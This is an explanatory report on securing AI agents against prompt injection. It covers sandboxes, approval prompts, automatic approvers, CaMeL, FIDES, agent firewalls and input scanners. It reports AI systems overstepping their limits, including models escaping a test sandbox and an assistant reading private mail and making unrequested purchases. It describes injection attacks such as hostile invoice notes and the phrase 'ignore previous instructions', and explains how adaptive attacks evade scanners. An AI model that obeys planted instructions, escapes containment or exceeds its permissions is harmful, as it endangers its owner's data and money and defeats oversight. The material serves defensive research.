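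A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, network connections and other resources it has permission to use. Pirch and colleagues tried five attacks on the files, settings and stored secrets of four agents. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, and at most one succeeded against each of the other three. But attackers could make all four agents send unauthorised messages. A sandbox can keep the office assistant away from the owner's other files, but it can't prevent misuse of a mail tool that needs to connect to outside systems.

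Sandboxes can also have flaws. According to Alhindi, the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 got out through a flaw in the package proxy, the environment's only exit. Some owners also never use the sandbox they have. Sophos, a security company, notes that OpenClaw's is optional.

The assistant can have its own account, perhaps with access to one mail folder and the calendar. The owner can then disable that account without losing their own access, and the assistant's actions can be told apart from the owner's in the mail server's records. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. If a token expires after an hour, someone who steals it the next day can't use it. Neither measure stops a hijacked assistant from misusing the access it has during the task.

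The harness can also keep credentials away from the agent by storing each one inside the tool that uses it. The agent can then ask the tool to act but can't copy the credential. Each credential should still cover only a narrow set of resources. Alhindi describes an attack in which a hostile comment in a public GitHub project led an agent to copy data from private projects, which it could do because its one token covered them all.

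### Approval prompts

The Rule of Two relies on human approval whenever a task needs all three properties, so it matters whether people read what they approve.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

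The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the automatic alternative it compared them with. Fatigue seems a better explanation than low stakes for why the testers got worse as the session went on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit or pressure to finish.

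People also turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script may not show what the script contains.

Yan's experiment is closer to the office assistant. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked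 only about 40%.

The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. It isn't clear why they approved more than the first group did. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The overreach came from the assistant itself, so the study doesn't show how people respond to an attacker's request. Still, the result suggests that owners should choose "never" where they can and keep prompts for the few actions that need a decision.

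When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. Users may simply dislike the plans they reject, but it still seems sensible for the office assistant to show the complete reply, its recipient and any attachments in one request, and not to ask about each search.

### Automatic approval

Companies now commonly respond to approval fatigue by having another model make the decision. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic approval was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by November 2026. Anthropic had announced in October that it would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, so it's no longer only for programmers.

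Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approving model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, or the agent's explanations. Text on a hostile page therefore can't reach the approver directly, and a hijacked agent can't sway it with justifications. A quick check flags suspicious actions for a slower check that uses reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

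OpenAI's version of automated review checks only the actions that would leave a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those, leaving three to refer to a person. The paper warns that the reviewer can't provide guarantees and that testers were able to mislead it.

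Automatic approval compares well with approval by tired people. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers had caught 13.6% of the same commands. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injection attacks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic approval. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the approver had very few attacks to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review, which reduced the success rate from 19% to about 6%.

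An outside test was much less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the approvers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The approvers allowed 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the approver let it delete someone else's.

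The approvers had little way of knowing that most of the 143 actions were unauthorised, because for 132 of them, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that the action broke. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the share of wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs.

This probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's 89%. Anthropic's commands were plainly dangerous, while those in the outside test were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. A hijacked office assistant would look more like the outside test, because it normally forwards contracts. The owner should therefore state who may receive contracts, and have ordinary code enforce that wherever possible. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic still recommends running agents in isolated environments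 alongside automatic approval.

### Dividing up networks and agents

Network engineers limit damage by segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only approved traffic between them. If a criminal takes over the computer at reception, the payroll server is still out of reach. Segmentation also works well for agents because ordinary code enforces the boundaries. Even if instructions injected through an email hijack the agent, the firewall still blocks its connection to payroll.

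In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues proposed applying similar divisions inside the agent by securing it like an operating system. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core program that decides what each user and program may do. Tools correspond to the requests programs make to the kernel, and the model's context to memory. A kernel has to protect a computer even when someone tricks its user, and they argue that a harness should do the same when someone tricks its model.

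Some operating system protections transfer directly to agents, including sandboxes and limits on communication, but memory separation is harder to transfer. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so one program can't read or alter another's. An agent's tools share one context, so text from one tool can influence how the model uses the next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only what it needs, but none of the four agents they studied did this.

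They tested the agents with 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries. Running on an open-weight Qwen model, OpenClaw failed against all 16, and IronClaw, which was designed for security, failed against seven. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without rewording, so a better model helps but is not a dependable defence.

Segmentation works less well when an agent needs wide access to be useful. A company can put its mail, files and accounts in separate zones, but an assistant with access to all of them reconnects them. Dividing the work into sessions, as in the table, restores some of the separation, but the agent can then no longer do tasks that need mail, files and accounts together.

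The Rule of Two can also fail when agents work in teams, because a restricted agent can pass hostile text to a more powerful one. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a company's suppliers. Each agent satisfied the rule by itself, and the one that read the email could otherwise only pass on work. But a team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change something. Alhindi mapped every path text could take between the agents and found that this was true of four of the five.

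To test this, Alhindi sent the team a genuine-looking invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the note passed through two other agents to the coordinator, which managed the list of payees. In seven runs, the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test because the team had already approved the invoices with the old details, but the next payment would have used the new ones. The kernel enforced every permission correctly, but it didn't read the messages that the agents were allowed to exchange.

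Alhindi fixed the problem by replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discarded the rest. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. The office assistant could use the same method for invoices or calendar invitations. It wouldn't work for summarising a customer's complaint, because the assistant needs the customer's own words. The designer then has to remove either private data or the power to act from every agent those words can reach, or find a way for an agent to use the words without letting them control its actions.

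## Separating instructions from data

Developers have tried two ways of letting an agent use text from strangers without obeying instructions in it. They can prompt or train the model to treat some text as data, or they can build the harness so that strangers' text never reaches the part of the system that chooses actions. Prompting and training are easier to add to an existing agent, but only redesigning the harness can guarantee that the agent won't obey those instructions, and it usually makes the agent less capable.

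### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) proposes altering untrusted text so that it constantly signals its origin to the model. The simplest version of spotlighting puts special symbols before and after a document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. An attacker who learns the symbols can type the closing one into an email and then add instructions that appear to come from outside the document. Datamarking is harder to get around because the harness replaces every space with a character such as ^, so "please find the invoice attached" becomes "please^find^the^invoice^attached". A third version converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

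Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents containing instructions to abandon the task and output a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a plain warning in the prompt made almost no difference, while placing symbols around the document roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3% in a summarising task, with no measurable loss on four language benchmarks. Encoding cut it to zero, but GPT-3.5 often misread the encoded text, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models.

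These were simple, fixed attacks on models from 2023. Google later tried a similar method on Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking the attack's trigger phrases into unfamiliar tokens, and that it would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If that's right, the markers disrupt known attack phrases more than they help the model identify where text came from. Ye and colleagues suspected the same weakness in models trained to resist injection.

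### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank their instructions. They compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with the kernel's privileges. OpenAI's current ranking puts system messages first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and tool outputs last.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow. Taking the roles in order of priority,

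Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model cannot obey both, so it ignores the user's request.

The rule only applies when instructions conflict, but the office assistant could both summarise the morning's mail and send a contract to a stranger. Read literally, the rule lets the assistant follow the hostile email's order unless a higher-ranking message tells it not to follow instructions in tool outputs.

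To train models to follow the ranking, Guo's team at OpenAI wrote tasks that each had a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only in a certain format, and a short program to check whether the model obeyed it. During training, a second model wrote, tested and revised lower-ranking messages meant to make the first model break the instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. When people attacked GPT-5 Mini and adapted their attempts, the trained version followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8% before training. Its answers in ordinary chat beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71% before training.

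The training helped, but the attackers still got through in about 12% of cases. Newer models do much better on standard attacks, as in Anthropic's 0.09% result, but a low rate is not a guarantee. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image-recognition models immune to deliberately altered pictures, without success. They think general-purpose agents that depend on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite tests in which attackers defeated a combination of trained defences every time.

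Ranking also depends on the harness labelling each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to anything that arrives under a privileged tag. Pirch and colleagues found that harnesses build the system prompt partly from the agent's memories, so a hostile line in a memory could reach the model with the highest rank. The ranks are also coarse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four levels. In OpenAI's ranking, an email from the owner's closest colleague has the same rank as one from a stranger, because both are tool output.

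### Six patterns for restricted agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask what useful agents people can build on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Their answer is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. It could open the latest invoice on request but not summarise it.
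- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the owner asks it to send today's calendar to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can change the message but can't add another tool call.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself misfiled but can't affect how the system treats the others.
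- Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model handles the results as named variables whose contents it can't see. Willison proposed this in 2023.
- Code-then-execute: the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- Context minimisation: the harness deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. Hostile text that someone pasted into the request then can't influence the final answer.

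All six design patterns give up some generality. The action selector is the safest and the least useful, while a program can express most of what an office assistant does.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known code-then-execute system. It adds a record of where each value came from and who may see it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's plans as restricted Python code and its security policies as Python functions that an interpreter runs whenever a plan calls a tool.

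Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise today's emails about the warehouse contract and send the summary to Dana, a colleague. One of those emails is the supplier's message with the hidden passage.

First, the privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a program along these lines:

```
emails = search_mail("warehouse contract", today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
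send_message(to=address_book("Dana"), body=summary)
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the emails under the name `emails`, tagged with their origin and permitted readers. It doesn't pass the emails to the privileged model.

On the second line, the quarantined model reads everything, including the hidden passage, which may well fool it. But it has no tools, so it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text as `summary` and tags it as derived from the emails.

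Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending messages. The recipient comes from the owner's request and address book, but the body comes from private mail, so the interpreter sends the message only if the policy allows Dana to read it.

However persuasive the email is, the attacker's instruction never runs because the program has no step that searches for the contract itself or sends a message to an outside address, though the attacker can still corrupt the summary.

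The policies matter most when an attacker could use the plan itself to carry out the attack. If the owner asks the assistant to send the contract to whatever address the supplier gave in the last email, the plan has to take the recipient from an email. The tag on the address is then the only sign of danger. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that the plan could serve the attacker in 47 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks, so the defence depended entirely on the policies. In the other 97, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the task would normally never use.

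### What CaMeL costs

The privileged model has to write code that handles each tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, therefore had to describe the exact format of every tool's results in advance. Even then, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so stronger models seem to be less affected by the restriction.

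Adding policies reduces task completion further. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of them without policies and 37.5% with them. A second model fell from 71% to the same 37.5%. These figures are rough because there were only 16 different tasks, but the drop is large. The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished, while five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. This small difference may understate the policies' value, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who could guess the plan would target the gaps that policies are meant to close.

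In two of the five successful attacks, the plan itself undid the separation between instructions and data. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose what the agent did.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can start with a public variable and change it only if a secret condition is true, such as a bank balance being below a threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it but otherwise leaves it public, even though the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false.

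To rule out such mistakes, they built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. Their banking agent, Randori, completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 while its policies were on, about as many as CaMeL completed without policies. Randori first tests its program on invented data, so that error messages caused by real, possibly hostile data can't influence how it repairs the code. The planner can also decide, before it reads anything, to accept certain untrusted data for a certain purpose, so that the agent can still do tasks such as paying a bill from a file. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of such a file with a false payment request.

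### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan one step at a time. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and checking them wherever the data goes. FIDES uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

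When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's labels keep the restrictions of both. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Dana, Tom and Lee may read one document and Tom, Lee and Priya may read another, only Tom and Lee may read a summary of both.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows the agent to send information only to people permitted to read it, which limits what a hijacker can steal but doesn't prevent hijacking. A tool's policy can require one or both, and can apply different rules to different inputs. For instance, it could require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but allow the body to come from the web.

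FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as the dual LLM pattern does, but the planner may open a variable and read it. Its context then counts as untrusted, so it can no longer take actions that require trust. The planner can avoid this by asking a quarantined model for a restricted answer. For example, if the owner asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the quarantined model first answers only yes or no. A policy can accept that answer because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile email can still create a false meeting, but it can't make the assistant forward a contract.

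With GPT-4o, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
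| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

The last column is encouraging for an office assistant, since the planner can settle the steps of almost all the office tasks in advance. FIDES still lost 16 points there, partly because GPT-4o confused its variables, and a stronger reasoning model did better. The perfect security score calls for some caution, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas an owner has to choose the labels without knowing where the attack will come from.

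### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to the secure agents. An ordinary agent with no policies can be used safely only if a person approves each consequential action, and the benchmark doesn't count those approvals. They therefore measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24%, FIDES 50%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59%.

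Prudentia is FIDES with a planner that is given the policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the owner to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the owner can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia cut the number of approvals across the whole benchmark from 37 to 19 and completed about as many tasks as FIDES.

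Fewer approval prompts should help, since Anthropic's testers quickly stopped reading theirs. But each approval now covers more, so if an owner vouches for an email containing an attacker's hidden passage, the attacker can use every action available to the planner. The experiment assumed that people would catch such attacks.

The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from benchmarks. Everyday products rely more on approval prompts and on the instruction ranking that providers already train into their models. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub's coding assistant, which runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user to approve the rest.

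### Fixed formats between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A hostile entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first agent fetched the entry safely, and the coordinating agent handled it safely as a variable, but then pasted the summary into its written instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, and its planner added an email to the attacker.

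The repair resembles the parameterised query that fixed SQL injection. The coordinator now sends an instruction and a separate set of variables, and the interpreter rejects any instruction containing text that came from a tool. In tests on five models, with 949 attacks on each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and none with the two channels. The extra channel lowered task success on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's immunity.

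Writing the whole plan beforehand works inside a company that controls all its agents. An assistant booking a hotel can't do this, because its next step depends on the replies of the hotel's agent. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) let the two agents talk but control the form of what gets through.

Their language converter turns each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as room type, price per night and cancellation policy. A model does the conversion because hotels can phrase a price in many ways. The model may be fooled, so ordinary code then checks its output. The code deletes any field outside the fixed set, requires a price to be a number, and accepts a room type only from a set of allowed values. Names can't be restricted this way, so the code replaces each with a placeholder. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions"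 reaches the assistant as "hotel_3", and the code restores the real name when the assistant replies.

A second firewall reduces the detail in the owner's data before the assistant receives it. For example, a home address becomes "the Paris area". This firewall never receives the other agent's messages, so that agent can't use them to manipulate it into revealing more.

In travel planning with GPT-5, attempts to manipulate the assistant succeeded 55% of the time without the firewalls and 3% of the time with both. The success rate of attempts to extract private data fell from 89% to 8%. During manipulation attempts, the assistant also covered slightly more of the task with the firewalls (97%) than without them (95%), perhaps because it had less sales talk to deal with. Each firewall adds one model call per turn. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025)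 proposes a similar fixed format for outside content.

An ordinary firewall couldn't check the supplier's email because free text has no fixed fields. The converter gives the text a fixed grammar, which simple code can then enforce, much as Alhindi's program did with invoices. But someone has to define that grammar. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive between 112 and 217 fields for each subject from sample conversations, and they expect the method to work less well for open-ended tasks such as writing code.

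### What separation leaves open

An attacker can sometimes succeed by supplying false data, without giving the assistant any orders. If the owner asks the assistant to pay the amount in a supplier's invoice, a false invoice is enough. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were of this kind. Garby and colleagues note that four independently built systems failed on similar cases, or on harmless quotations that the benchmark counted as attacks. They regard this as a limit of tracking where information comes from, because the tag can show that a stranger wrote the invoice but not that the invoice is false.

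A fixed format doesn't help either. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded consisted of valid offers the owner hadn't asked for, mostly insurance extras. They also warn that a false offer may look more credible once the converter has removed the pushy language around it. People face the same frauds without AI, and the usual remedies still apply, such as confirming new bank details by calling a phone number already on file.

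Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, such as a colleague's email listing jobs to do. The agent's owner can list the permitted jobs in advance, mark the email as trusted, or approve each action. Each option reduces the agent's independence or its protection against hijacking.

Somebody also has to write the policies and labels, and decide which actions are harmless. By default, FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in such an answer, so an owner whose software displays images would need to check answers as well. CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tool descriptions are honest. A hostile skill from ClawHub would put its text directly into the planner's input.

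## Filtering what the agent reads and where it can send data

Few everyday agents use designs like CaMeL or FIDES, so most still read strangers' text directly. The harness can give these agents an inbound filter, which checks emails, web pages and tool results before the model reads them, and an outbound filter, which checks where the agent is trying to send data or connect. Network firewalls also filter in both directions, but agent developers can reuse much more of their outbound filtering than their inbound filtering.

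### How scanners work

An input classifier, or scanner, is a model trained to tell hostile text from harmless text. When a tool returns an email, the harness passes it to the scanner before adding it to the agent's context. The scanner gives the email a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness can drop the email, stop the task and ask the owner, or let the email through and warn the agent.

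In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) calls filtering the easiest defence to deploy, because it needs no change to the agent or its model. Anthropic scans all untrusted content its browser agent reads, looking for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive parts of a page.

David C advises against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, although it would take even fewer resources, because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

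Network packets are easier to filter than prompt injections. Every packet carries its destination address in a fixed position, and the network uses that address to deliver it, so an attacker who changes the address to get past the filter also changes where the packet goes. Rewording an injection to get past a filter doesn't make it less effective, as long as the agent still understands it.

A trained scanner handles rewording better than a list does, because it can recognise text that resembles its training examples without matching them exactly. But it still has to judge intent from wording, and a sentence like "Please send the signed contract to the address below" may be an attack in one email and a normal request in another.

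### A million items a day

Suppose a company's agents read a million items a day, of which ten are hostile. This is about the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, though mailboxes may differ. The company's scanner catches 99% of hostile items and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

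Only about one alarm in 500 is real. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

An office assistant that reads 200 items a day would raise one false alarm a day and encounter a hostile item about once every 500 days. By then its owner would have dismissed about 500 false alarms and would probably dismiss the real one too.

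Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a scanner that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time on the company's traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore argues for judging scanners at settings that produce few false alarms, since each false alarm can interrupt legitimate work and make people trust the scanner less.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives 0.5% as the best rate among a group of recently published classifiers. The classifier with that rate was tested on only 465 records, so the figure represents one or two false alarms. Those records also came from the same collection as its training data.

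The result also depends on how common attacks are. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. If 1% of the items it scanned were hostile, the same scanner would raise 9,900 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. But Check Point's figure counts detections, and a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about as many prompts even if none were attacks. False alarms alone wouldn't explain the fivefold rise unless the detector or the traffic changed.

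False alarms do less harm if nobody has to investigate each one. For example, the harness could respond to an alarm by withholding the assistant's sending tool for the rest of the session. The owner would then have to send the occasional message by hand, which is a fairly minor inconvenience.

### Scanners inside an agent

Developers often choose a scanner by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested fifteen scanners in two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, to see whether those scores predict how a scanner performs inside an agent. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any model, which produced results that were certain to be harmless, and then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls.

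False-alarm rates on the harmless results ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the AgentDojo results, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because a task usually needs several tool results. It had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a low false-alarm rate on prose doesn't guarantee a low rate on an agent's data.

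The table shows how many attacks four of the detectors caught when Liu set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks planted in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |

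PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains its high score there. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 56% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and those benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results.

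An owner can easily check part of this by running a scanner over a month of the assistant's old mail and counting the alarms. Measuring how many attacks the scanner would catch is harder. Liu used only fixed attacks from published collections and treats the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who targets a particular detector would evade it more often.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. They included four scanners, prompting methods such as spotlighting, and models trained to resist attacks.

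An adaptive attack is one redesigned against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues used a repeating loop in which the attacker proposes a text, scores how well it works, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. They ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better scores.
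- Search has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per scenario.
- Human testing drew more than 500 people to an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

They tailored their methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. The table shows the four scanners protecting an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two attack columns give the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, and the last column counts only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

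| Scanner | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely but failed in most scenarios once the attacker adapted. It also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the attacker's search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a scanner and in 49% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures.

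Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notes. They often presented the attacker's action as a routine step to complete before the user's task, such as logging a request or confirming a change. A scanner strict enough to catch such notes would also flag much genuine office mail.

A defence called MELON checks the agent's tool calls rather than the wording of the tool results. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the same tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. The search for attack texts found some that triggered the attack only in the first run. It succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one model without using information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with that information.

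People did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the human competitors together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%.

These attackers could see the scanner's score after each attempt and try again hundreds of times without anyone noticing, which a criminal emailing someone normally can't do. But anyone can download Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard and practise on them privately, and the median successful search against them needed fewer than 50 attempts on Gemini. An owner therefore shouldn't count on a public scanner to stop someone who has prepared for it.

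The results don't apply to CaMeL and similar designs, which Nasr and colleagues left out because the attacks would have failed by design in most of their scenarios. They still consider scanners useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most injections on the public web appear to be unsophisticated.

One response is to train the scanner against an attacker that also adapts. *WARD* (2026) describes a scanner for web agents whose developers repeatedly search for texts that get past it and train it on them. It reports that no attacks succeeded on a benchmark when the scanner ran alongside two browsing and computer-use agents. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training has made image-recognition models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

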